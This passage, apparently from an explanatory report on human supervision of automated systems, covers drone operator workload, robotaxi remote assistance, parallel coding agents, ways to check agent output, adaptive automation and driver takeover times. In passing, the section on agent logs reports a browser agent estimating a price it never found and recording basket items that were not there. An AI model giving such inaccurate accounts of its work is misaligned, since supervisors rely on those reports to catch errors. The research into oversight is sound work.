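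Other errors understate the operator's workload. The 90-second figure comes from supervising a single drone, and calls may take longer when the operator has to recall which of 14 problems this one is. With Olsen and Wood's bouncing robots, each interaction appeared to take more effort when people had more robots moving. If calls took two minutes, 14 drones would keep the operator busy 93 per cent of the time.

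The calculation also assumes that the operator only answers calls. The single-drone budget included 12 five-second scans an hour, which bring each drone's total to 240 seconds. At the 70 per cent limit the operator has 2,520 seconds available each hour, enough for ten drones, which is four fewer than without the scans. That is a large reduction, so the company should first ask whether an alarm could replace the scans.

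### Remote assistants for driverless taxis

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time and share a fleet of 3,000 driverless taxis, or about 43 vehicles for each assistant.

That ratio is not a fan-out, because the fleet includes vehicles that are not carrying passengers, and no assistant is assigned a set of cars to watch. Waymo explains in a letter to Senator Edward Markey, also from February 2026, that a car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, and the system assigns the request to a free assistant with the right training. The assistant may only need to check whether the car is empty or clean, or may suggest a path round an obstacle. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and the assistant then returns to the pool. Meanwhile, the car keeps driving itself, can reject the advice, and usually resolves the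 situation before the answer arrives. A separate team within the 70 deals with collisions and the police.

The disclosed numbers are enough to calculate the most help each trip could get on average. Waymo provides over 400,000 trips a week, or about 2,400 an hour. Seventy assistants who never paused would have about 106 seconds for each trip, and if they were busy 70 per cent of the time, they would have 74. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that none of the seven companies questioned would disclose how often their vehicles need help. Without that frequency, an outsider can't tell how much of this time the cars use, or whether 43 vehicles per assistant is comfortable or close to the limit.

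Pooling shortens waits. If five drone operators each had their own 14 drones, calls would wait 3.5 minutes on average in the simple model, even when a colleague was idle. If the five shared all 70 drones, each would be just as busy, but the average wait would fall to about 23 seconds. However, whoever answers has probably never seen the drone before and has to work out its situation from nothing. Pooling therefore suits short, self-contained questions better than problems with a long history.

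A fast answer from a remote assistant can also be wrong. The Markey report describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car's ability to reject advice did not prevent the mistake.

The machine's behavior while it waits matters as much as the length of the wait. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, says in its letter that a truck should still be safe if its request goes unanswered, for example by pulling off the freeway. Tesla's letter describes a more demanding arrangement, in which assistants may take direct control of a car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. They can't supervise anything else while they do this.

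### When every machine calls at once

The queue calculations so far all assume that machines need help independently of one another, but a storm could strand all 14 drones at once. The operator would then need 21 minutes to help them all, and the average drone would wait nearly ten minutes. Seven would wait longer than ten minutes and run out of hovering time. The operator's average workload for the month would hardly change, so checking the fan-out and the 70 per cent limit would not reveal the risk.

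On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests for confirmation spiked. The resulting backlog delayed some responses and added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

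A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car as a separate request cannot choose that order.

A company can't keep enough people on duty for the worst hour of the year, but it can limit how many machines are running. The robotaxi company Zoox told Senator Markey that it monitors in real time how busy its assistants are. If they become too busy, it brings in more assistants, transfers work to another centre or makes fewer taxis available. The drone company could likewise ground part of its fleet when the forecast is poor.

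Another remedy is to let one order cover many machines. If a single command sends all 14 drones to their nearest safe landing site, the operator makes one decision, and the number of drones barely affects how long it takes. Military swarms rely on this. Julie Adams and colleagues studied a commander who supervised about 100 aerial and ground robots in OFFSET, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The commander gave orders to groups, and software worked out what each robot should do. The commander's workload, estimated from body sensors, sometimes exceeded the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions.

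The fan-out formula does not fit such a swarm, because the operator spends interaction time on each order rather than on each robot. Robots with a common mission can share an order, but a delivery drone stuck over a garden and another with a damaged parcel need separate decisions, so the result does not mean that one person could supervise 100 delivery drones. The comparison is useful mainly for emergencies, when the drones may well have the same problem.

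### Parallel coding agents

Software developers now face the same question when they run several coding agents at once. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who did this regularly, then built a tool to help. The developers most commonly ran three agents at a time. Their individual maximums were usually between three and eight, although one had delegated small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud.

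Their difficulties resemble Cummings and Mitchell's waiting times. Developers would return to an agent and find it had been waiting for an answer to a question they had never seen. They also forgot what they had asked each agent to do. Coding agents can also interfere with each other by editing the same files, while delivery drones mostly don't interfere with each other. One developer found that reconciling the overlapping changes took longer than doing the jobs one after another.

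The tool plans which jobs can run at the same time, records each agent's work, and shows on a dashboard which agents need attention. Long and colleagues tested it on 16 other developers, who had 20 minutes to complete six small programming jobs with the tool and another 20 minutes for six similar jobs without it.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed, out of six | 4.2 | 5.7 |
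| Jobs completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Noticing when an agent had finished or needed help (rating out of 7) | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (rating out of 7) | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Feeling in control (rating out of 7) | 3.9 | 4.3 |

Throughput rose by 63 per cent with only about one more agent, which suggests that developers lost a lot of time to poor planning and unnoticed questions. Neither the small rise in feeling in control nor the change in how successfully developers thought they had redirected their agents was statistically significant. Developers can tell that an agent has stopped much more easily than they can tell whether its work is right.

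The experiment left out much of that harder job. Participants didn't have to review code or merge changes, and the researchers only lightly checked that each task had been done. Most participants were also fairly new to running agents in parallel, so experienced developers with their own methods might gain less. The results are good evidence that a dashboard shortens the time agents wait for attention, but they don't show that one person can responsibly supervise three agents.

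Review time probably sets the lower limit. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent works for 20 minutes and a developer needs ten minutes to review the result. The fan-out is 20/10 + 1, or three agents, and the developer finishes six reviews an hour. If a faster model does the same work in five minutes, the fan-out falls to 1.5, but the developer still finishes six reviews an hour. As with the fast robots, the number of agents is a poor guide to output. Here the developer can get more done only by making reviews quicker or reviewing less.

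A Boston Consulting Group survey of US workers, published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2026, also points to a limit of about three. The design company Big Medium quotes the survey as finding that productivity rose significantly when people went from one AI tool to two, rose less with a third, and dipped beyond three. Work that required a high degree of oversight was associated with 14 per cent more mental effort, 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent greater information overload than work that required little.

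Neither number should become a rule. The number of tools a worker uses doesn't show how many agents they supervise at once, since one coding tool can run ten agents and a worker may use four tools one after another. People who use many tools may also have more complicated jobs, which could explain the dip. The survey is more convincing as evidence that supervision is tiring, so a developer who can manage five agents for 20 minutes may not be able to manage them all day.

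### When calls are rare

Better software eventually leaves the operator with too little to do. If each drone needs help only once in 100 hours of flying, an operator with 14 drones would get about one call per shift. Cummings and Mitchell note that boredom and complacency can reduce situation awareness just as overload can. The operator may therefore be slow to notice that call and out of practice at answering it.

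In long, quiet simulated missions with unmanned vehicles, low workload did not necessarily hurt operators' performance. Operators tended to keep themselves considerably busier than the mission required. But the extra activity may be of little use, and some of it could create work for the automation, for example when operators change plans that were already good.

The number of drones needed to keep an operator from getting bored can be far higher than the number one person can rescue. If each drone needs one 90-second call per 100 hours, the fan-out formula allows 4,000 drones per operator, enough to keep the operator busy on an ordinary day. But if a storm stranded just 5 per cent of them, the operator would face 200 calls and five hours of work.

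Giving the operator other work fills idle time, but it suits only drones that alert the operator when they fail, because busy people tend to stop checking reliable automation. Sharing the fleet among a pool of operators can also help, provided the company puts fewer people on duty than it would if each operator had a fixed group of drones. Each person on duty then gets calls often enough to stay in practice, while others remain on standby in case of a storm.

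## Making the machine's work easier to check

When review time limits how many machines a person can supervise, faster checks let them supervise more. The speed of a check depends mainly on whether the supervisor can test the result without repeating the reasoning behind it.

### When checking costs less than doing

A sudoku may take half an hour to solve, but anyone can confirm in a minute or two that each row, column and box of the solution contains every digit once. Most delegated work is only partly this easy to check. If software plans a route for 40 parcels, the operator can quickly check that all 40 addresses are on it and that no leg crosses a no-fly area. But to check that no shorter route exists, the operator would have to search for one, which is the job they delegated.

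Delegation saves effort only if:

instructing + checking + expected correction < doing it oneself

Expected correction is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the time it takes to put right. Suppose, for illustration, that planning the day's routes by hand takes the operator 60 minutes. Instructing the software takes five minutes and checking its plan takes 20. Three plans in ten contain a mistake, which takes 30 minutes to correct. The total is:

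5 + 20 + 0.3 × 30 = 34 minutes

Delegation saves 26 minutes a day. It would stop saving time if the check took more than 46 minutes, which might happen if the operator had to work out every route again.

Careless checking makes delegation look even better. If the operator checks for only five minutes and catches half of the mistakes, the total falls to 5 + 5 + 0.15 × 30 = 14.5 minutes. But a mistake gets through on 15 days in 100. If each one loses the company three hours, that adds an average of 27 minutes a day and brings the true total to 41.5 minutes. The designer should therefore add the time lost to missed mistakes to the left side of the condition, and the time lost to the operator's own planning mistakes to the right.

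People can also be wrong about whether delegation saves them time. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites a study in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools are now old, but the result is a reason to time the work instead of asking people how long it took.

### The strain of checking

Checking can also be tiring. Fan, Liu and colleagues studied this in *When Help Hurts*, a 2026 human–computer interaction conference paper. According to CHI 2026 map's review, the study, with 60 people and three Python programming tasks, compared working without AI to three ways of using the same AI model: suggestions in the code, a chat window and a structured form for requests. With AI, people reported less workload, finished faster and wrote more correct code.

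Stress and fatigue nevertheless rose as people went from task to task. An index of "verification load" statistically accounted for part of the rise. It combined failures, the time before the code first compiled, rewriting, pauses and switches between activities. These are indirect signs of checking, since a person may pause to think about the problem itself, and failed code is stressful whoever wrote it. Most of the data came from a single session, so the study can't show whether people adapt over months.

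Other evidence on workload is mixed. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), a code-reading experiment with a response-time probe, found that AI assistance increased workload. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, half reported both a lower workload and demanding supervision. Engineers in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) described moving from writing code to supervising it. The study's measurements showed that the balance between creating and verifying had changed, but reviewing had not increased. Checking may therefore feel like a bigger part of the job partly because engineers do less of the other work.

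### Reading an agent's log

An agent can keep a log of its steps for the supervisor to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such logs, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent in these studies, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and records its plan, actions and reasons, along with a series of screenshots.

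In the initial study, people gave the agent three jobs at once and could correct it as it worked. One of nine attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site. Ten of twelve attempts to work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes failed. In six of those, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

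The full log was long and repetitive, so many people looked mainly at the final answer and read further only if it seemed odd. They could therefore miss an estimated ticket price, which can look normal. Closer reading would not always have helped either, because one log recorded that three items had been added to a basket when it contained only two.

The researchers then made three kinds of summary by hand and asked people to judge whether finished answers were right. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a short text with links to evidence. The third was a specification, which listed the assumptions behind the answer and the task's requirements, with ticks beside the requirements the agent had apparently met.

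| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with linked evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences, so the reasons people gave for their mistakes are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this error more likely because "find the youth price" is a sensible step even when the agent did not find the price.

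For the final study, the researchers linked the specification to the full log, so that clicking a requirement showed the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people identified a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
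| Confidence when they accepted a right answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer right answers rather than from finding more errors. The published averages imply that people rejected two right answers with the ordinary log and none with the new one, and that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The gain in speed is uncertain because its 95 per cent confidence interval includes no difference.

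The change in confidence when people accepted wrong answers is a little better supported, since its interval just excludes zero. With the ordinary log, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, and that doubt could have prompted them to check again. With the new display, they were about equally sure of both.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to this. The display ticked a requirement whenever the agent's log recorded it as met, even if the log was wrong. A designer could reserve ticks for requirements that a separate test has confirmed. The comparison may understate the value of the new display, because people could use the browser and many did the task themselves. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

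### Passing tests that miss the defect

Programmers can check an agent's code by running it, but they have to choose tests that would expose any mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the compulsory tests did not detect. The researchers had explained that these tests covered only basic functions.

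People found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. Most had made some effort to check it:

| How far people got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made a check beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
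| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two fixes came from a general check and from reading and editing the code directly. The largest loss came in choosing what to check. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

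Self-described advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the defects and beginners fixed 17 per cent, although the groups had only seven and six members. Beginners were not proportionately less confident. An agent can therefore produce code that its supervisor cannot check but feels sure about.

Feedback may help people choose better checks. After seeing how their first three solutions had done, participants fixed 51 per cent of the hidden defects, up from 28 per cent. They were no more likely than before to make extra checks, but they more often recognised a defect when they had evidence of it. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

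A visible failure seemed to have a shorter effect. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after code that failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence that one success is enough to make people relax. A list of the requirements that the tests do not cover might be a more dependable aid, because it would show the supervisor where to look.

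### Transparency and explanations

Human factors researchers make a broader case for showing people what automation is doing. If more automation makes failures harder to handle, designers can automate less, but they lose some of automation's benefits. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, proposes transparency as an alternative. A transparent display explains what the automation is doing and why, or clearly presents the data it is using. Wickens suggests that if people handle failures badly because they have lost situation awareness, such a display should help them without reducing the benefits of automation.

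In experiments by Fitri Trapsilawati, a computer recommended ways to keep aircraft apart to 48 people who had experience of air traffic control. Ordinary radar shows traffic from above, which makes vertical conflicts hard to picture, so half of the participants also had a side view showing the aircraft's heights. After several sessions of perfect advice, the computer recommended a manoeuvre that would bring an aircraft into conflict with another one. Participants with the side view handled this first failure much better than the others. They also did slightly better when the advice was correct, and they knew more about the traffic.

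This result supports the argument, but it doesn't show that people need to understand the automation's reasoning. The side view gave controllers information they had lacked, which let them check the advice directly by looking for another aircraft at the recommended height.

The information a display adds also takes time to read. In a hypothetical case where ten drones each propose 12 detours an hour and the operator needs five seconds to read each explanation, reading takes ten minutes of every hour. Felder and colleagues measured a similar effect with 16 developers. Their system presented a coding agent's plan as an editable document that set out its assumptions, decisions and tests of success. Developers felt more in control than they did with the agents' usual plans, and more of their corrections concerned what the software should do, but they took longer to review and revise the plans.

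Explanations can make people trust a wrong answer. Experiments before 2023 had often found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In their five studies, a total of 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI system. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to verify. They helped less when the maze was easy or the explanation was hard to follow. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

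Some of the research that Felder and colleagues review is less encouraging. Explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations whether or not they were correct, and people also trusted plausible plans when they shouldn't have. But showing sources could help people judge when to rely on an answer. These findings are compatible with those of Vasconcelos and colleagues if explanations help mainly by giving people something they can test. A reader can open a source and see that it doesn't support a claim, but may have no similar way to check a fluent argument.

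### Choosing an aid to checking

Tests, summaries, highlighted changes and reversible actions all reduce the supervisor's work, but each can conceal different mistakes.

| Aid | What it spares the supervisor | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Working out how the machine reached the result | Requirements that no test covers, and mistakes in the tests |
| Summaries | Reading the full record | A step carried out badly, or a false entry copied from the record |
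| Highlighted changes | Rereading everything that stayed the same | A necessary change that is missing, or a new problem in an unchanged part |
| Reversible actions | Checking before the machine acts | A mistake that nobody notices until other work depends on it |

Tests are most useful when the supervisor can judge them more easily than the work itself. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 programmers to decide which, if any, of five AI-written versions of a short function was correct. With no help, they were right 40 per cent of the time. In another version, they first said whether each of two example results was correct, and the system removed any code that conflicted with their answers. Their accuracy rose to 84 per cent, and their average rating of mental load fell from 45 to 28 out of 100. They took no longer, even counting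 the time spent on the examples.

When programmers had to supply the example results themselves, accuracy was 64 per cent, not significantly better than with no help. One question asked for the smallest number missing from 1, 2, 4 and 6, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the answer 0 agreed with it, but half of those who had to work it out wrote 3, so the system discarded the correct code. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved a 3 if the system had suggested it. The researchers had chosen tests that would eliminate one or two of the wrong versions, so tests in ordinary use may help less.

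Highlighting changes would help in Olson's example of the flight computer that deletes altitude limits, because the pilot would see a list of the deleted limits. Highlighting helps less when the machine fails to make a necessary change. If a coding agent changes how a program stores prices but doesn't update the invoice page, the highlighted code may look correct while the invoices are wrong.

Supervisors can put off checking when actions are reversible. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, five of whom had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or inspect it later. One said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes when the software went into use.

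Undoing a mistake takes more work as other changes build on it. Suppose an agent makes one change an hour and the developer needs ten minutes to recheck each change made after a faulty one. Rechecking takes ten minutes if the developer finds the fault after an hour, and 80 minutes if they find it after eight hours. A team that relies on undo should therefore set a point by which someone must check the work, such as before another agent starts to build on it.

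## Moving control between machine and person

A developer can undo an agent's work at a convenient moment, and nothing gets worse in the meantime. Supervisors of drones, aircraft and cars have less choice about when to take back control. In a planned transfer, the machine can keep the task safe until the person is ready. In a forced transfer, the machine has failed or reached its limits, and the person has to act at once. The person needs time to reorient in either case, which adds to their workload in a planned transfer and leaves them less time to prevent damage in a forced one.

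### Who decides when to switch

Automation is adaptive if the machine reallocates tasks during the work, and adaptable if the person does. When a storm arrives, for example, the drone software could start approving minor detours by itself (adaptive) or wait for the operator to hand over that job (adaptable). Either design could correct clumsy automation by taking on work when the supervisor is busy and returning it when the supervisor has time.

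*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment by Hilburn and colleagues with military air traffic controllers. Software worked out the best descent path for each aircraft, either all the time or only when traffic was heavy. Measurements of the controllers' pupils and heart rates indicated a lower workload when the software ran only in heavy traffic. This may be because software that runs all the time also needs supervising in quiet periods.

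An adaptive system needs a trigger, and researchers have tried four main ones. The table applies each to the drone operator.

| Trigger | When the software takes over detours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | The wind passes a set speed | Designers must foresee the event, and the operator may be coping well |
| Measured performance | The operator starts answering late | A decline can take from tens of seconds to many minutes to show |
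| Physiological signals | Heart rate or brain activity suggests overload | The signals also change for other reasons |
| Model of the operator | A model predicts overload at this point in the shift | Operators differ from the model and from each other |

Hybrid systems combine several triggers, for example by requiring both a storm and a run of late answers.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo also report a test of a performance trigger. People supervised an aerial and a ground robot, answered messages and watched for changes on a map. In one version, software always identified the aerial robot's targets. In the other, adaptive version, it did so only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the map changes. People noticed more changes with either version than with no help, and most with the adaptive one. Both versions also reduced workload. The experimenters could score people's performance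 immediately because they had planted the changes. A drone company would need a similar measure from its operators' real work, or would have to give them an extra task just to measure their performance.

In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) combined 35 studies from several industries. With adaptive automation, workload was about half a standard deviation lower (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.75) and performance was about a third of a standard deviation better (0.10 to 0.60). Triggers based on the person's state brought the largest gains. Triggers based on performance brought the smallest and least consistent gains, and some operators found it stressful that the machine might take over whenever their performance dropped. The averages probably overstate the benefits of adaptive automation, because some studies compared it with no automation at all. They also include systems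 in which the user did the switching, so they don't show whether the person or the machine should control it.

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, addressed that question more directly. People managed resources and watched for automation failures while a third task, tracking a target, switched between automatic and manual control. In the first experiment, electrodes on the scalp controlled the switching through an index of engagement:

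engagement = 20 × beta/(alpha + theta)

Beta is the share of the brain's electrical activity at fast frequencies, and alpha and theta are the shares at slower frequencies. The software updated the index every two seconds, using the previous 20 seconds of data. In the second experiment, people pressed a button to automate the tracking for ten seconds. In both experiments, each person who controlled the switching had a partner who experienced the same switches at the same times without controlling them.

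The brain-controlled system made no significant difference to performance, although people prone to complacency had better situation awareness with it. People who used the button reported a higher workload than their partners and managed resources less well. Since both groups had the same amount of automation, the likely cause is the effort of deciding when to use it. But each press gave only ten seconds of relief, and an operator who could hand over a task for half an hour would have far fewer decisions to make.

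### Handing a task back on purpose

Machines can also return work to people to keep them in practice. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this over three 30-minute sessions, using the kind of flight simulation in which people had missed most failures of a reliable engine monitor. Halfway through the second session, one group took over the engine monitoring by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took over. The remaining participants never did.

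Everyone detected few failures during the first 40 minutes of automation. The two groups that then did the task manually for ten minutes detected significantly more afterward. This remedy takes little time, and the version that returned the task only to poor monitors avoided interrupting people who didn't need it. The drone company could try it by having each operator plan detours by hand for ten minutes in the middle of a shift. But the experiment ended 40 minutes after the manual period, so it doesn't show how often operators would need to repeat the manual work.

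Something is lost each time a person takes back control, so frequent switching could cancel the benefit. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 people alternated between manual and automatic control in ten-minute blocks. Automating one task improved performance on some of the others, though less so with practice, and the researchers found no significant loss when people went back to manual control. But each group had only six people, and the researchers averaged performance over whole blocks, so a pilot could fly badly for the first 15 seconds without much effect on the average.

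*Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation in adaptive function allocation* looked separately at the 15 seconds after each automatic period. The pattern of results changed in that window, with pilots trading performance on one task against another. The paper concludes that very short cycles disrupt people who are doing several things at once. To learn how a transfer affects performance, designers should therefore measure the first seconds after it as well as the average.

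How much of a task the machine takes over and how long it keeps control have different effects. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, gave people a monitoring task alongside a control task that a computer took over for 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the time, at a low, intermediate or high level. Performance on the control task and awareness of its state depended mainly on the level. People performed best at a low level and were more aware at intermediate levels, but the better awareness did not improve performance or reduce workload. Workload depended mainly on how long the computer had control. People did better on the monitoring task the longer the computer controlled the other one.

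The level of automation that worked best on its own did not work best with the duration that was best on its own, so a designer can't choose the two separately and expect the benefits to add up. The computer also took over for fixed shares of the time, regardless of whether people needed help, so the experiment provides evidence about sharing a task over time but little about whether a machine can pick the right moment to switch.

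### Calling a play

Handing over a task takes less effort if the person and the machine already share a definition of what it involves. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, proposed a delegation interface modelled on a sports team's playbook. A coach names a play, and each player knows what to do. Similarly, the supervisor and the machine share a list of tasks, each broken down into smaller ones, and the supervisor can delegate a whole task or any of the smaller ones within it.

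The drone company might define a play called "storm landing", in which the software chooses a depot for each drone, sets the landing order, brings the drones down and reports any that couldn't land. The operator could call the whole play in five seconds. With half a minute to spare, the operator could add that drone 4 must land first and that one depot is closed. With two minutes, the operator could also read the resulting plan before approving it. Even that is far less than the 21 minutes needed to help 14 stranded drones one at a time. (All these times are illustrative.)

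Delegating with plays lets the supervisor decide how much to specify each time, which avoids some of the trouble with fixed levels of automation. Miller and Parasuraman therefore redefine a level of automation as a pattern of who performs each task and who has the authority to do so. Plays also limit surprises, since the machine changes its role only when the supervisor tells it to.

Delegating through plays written in advance moves the work to an earlier time. Somebody has to write the plays, and operators have to learn exactly what each one includes. No play will fit an emergency that nobody foresaw. Miller and Parasuraman built a prototype for planning uncrewed aircraft missions. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo described the evidence from simulations as preliminary and doubted that anyone yet knew whether delegation would still help under heavy workload and stress.

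### Extra work or surprise

The choice between adaptable and adaptive automation is largely a choice between two problems for the supervisor. Adaptable automation gives them another decision to make, often when they are busiest. Adaptive automation makes that decision for them, but they may not understand why its role has changed, or may not notice the change.

Suppose, for illustration, that the drone software and its operator exchange tasks six times an hour. If the operator decides, each exchange takes 15 seconds, or 90 seconds an hour. If the software decides, the operator needs five seconds to read each notice, plus another 40 seconds to understand and reverse each change that was a mistake. With x mistakes an hour, the software's choice takes less of the operator's time when:

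30 + 40x < 90, so x < 1.5

Adaptive switching therefore creates less work for the operator as long as fewer than one change in four is a mistake. But this counts only the changes the operator notices. If the software hands back responsibility for detours during a phone call and the operator misses the notice, nobody plans detours. Having both the software and the operator plan them wastes effort but is much less dangerous. The software should therefore keep doing any task it is returning until the operator accepts it, even if it can take on new tasks without the operator's approval.

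Mixed arrangements can reduce both costs. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that the operator set the conditions for switching before a mission, and that the machine either ask permission or announce a change that the operator can stop. They would let the machine act without permission only for specified safety responses. *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* describes a simulated robotic arm system in which tasks were reallocated by default, but operators could override this when they wanted to and had time. The system improved performance in a comparison with fixed, adaptive and adaptable designs.

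### Cars that need watching

All these arrangements depend on somebody being ready to take over. Driving shows what happens when a design requires that readiness but does little to maintain it. The Society of Automotive Engineers ranks driving automation from level 0 (manual) to level 5 (full automation). The important boundary for a supervisor is between level 2 (partial automation) and level 3 (conditional automation). Both control speed and steering, so they can feel identical on a clear motorway.

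| System | What the driver must do | What brings the driver's eyes back to the road |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control, which controls speed and distance | Steer and watch | The need to keep steering |
| Partial automation (level 2) | Watch, and take over at any moment, perhaps without warning | Only the driver's own effort, or a reminder |
| Conditional automation (level 3) | Take over when the car asks | The car's request |

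De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, cite evidence that people who steer by hand need to look at the road and correct their steering at least every three seconds. Drivers using cruise control still need to do this. Partial automation removes that need, but drivers are still expected to watch the road. Under conditional automation they no longer have to watch it, but the car must detect its own limits early enough to call them back.

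De Winter and colleagues combined 32 studies that measured workload by questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 100. Average workload was 43.5 for manual driving, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control and 22.7 with "highly automated" driving. In 12 studies that gave drivers tasks on an in-car screen, drivers completed 12 per cent more tasks with cruise control than in manual driving, and 161 per cent more with high automation. Whether drivers were safer depended on how they used their spare capacity. Those with a reason to look for objects around the car could be more aware of them than manual drivers, while those who turned to other activities were less aware.

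In these averages, any system that controlled both speed and steering counts as highly automated, whether or not the driver had to watch, so the averages can't show what happens to a driver who still has to supervise. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) isolates that case by comparing manual driving with partial automation in 41 studies (19 on real roads) with 1,482 participants.

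| Measure | Independent samples | Average change with partial automation, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 26 | 0.04 lower | 0.08 higher to 0.15 lower |
| Looking away from the road and other relevant areas | 17 | 0.51 more | 0.29 to 0.73 more |
| Doing other tasks | 10 | 0.28 more | 0.05 to 0.51 more |

The narrow interval for workload makes a large average benefit from automation unlikely. The result depends on how researchers measured workload, though. Drivers rated manual driving as more demanding than automated driving when they had a second task in both conditions, and about equally demanding when they didn't. Reaction-time tests suggested slightly more workload with automation, but boredom can also slow reactions.

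Of the other two findings, the one on gaze is more secure, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign that journals had favoured positive results. The increase in other tasks came mainly from three simulator samples. On real roads, the difference was small and not statistically significant. However, an experimenter sat in the car in nearly all the road studies they discuss, and people may be less willing to pick up a phone with somebody beside them.

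Together, the two reviews suggest that drivers who must keep watching the road under partial automation look away more anyway, while their workload falls little or not at all on average. Automation that allows drivers to look away reduces their workload substantially.

### How long a takeover takes

Takeover time usually means how long a driver takes to start steering or braking after the car requests a takeover or a critical event begins. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, analysed 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 85 metres in that time.

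Average takeover times for individual experimental conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20 seconds. People took longer when they were holding a device or looking at another task. They were faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, if a sound or vibration alerted them, or if the situation was urgent. Drivers may respond to urgent requests before they understand what is happening, so these faster takeovers are not necessarily safer. A first touch of the brake is also weak evidence that the driver can handle the next ten seconds.

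Designers should be wary of using the average takeover time as a deadline. Conditions with longer average times also had more variation between drivers, so a car that allowed exactly the average time would warn some drivers too early and others much too late. The experiments also probably make people look quicker than they are in everyday driving, because participants know that something is likely to happen, unlike a driver on their two-hundredth uneventful commute.

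UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping at level 3, gives drivers considerably more time than average to take over. If the driver doesn't respond to a request, the car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop. This turns most forced transfers into planned ones, but it works only when the car can detect a limit in advance, such as the end of a motorway, or can still drive safely after a fault.

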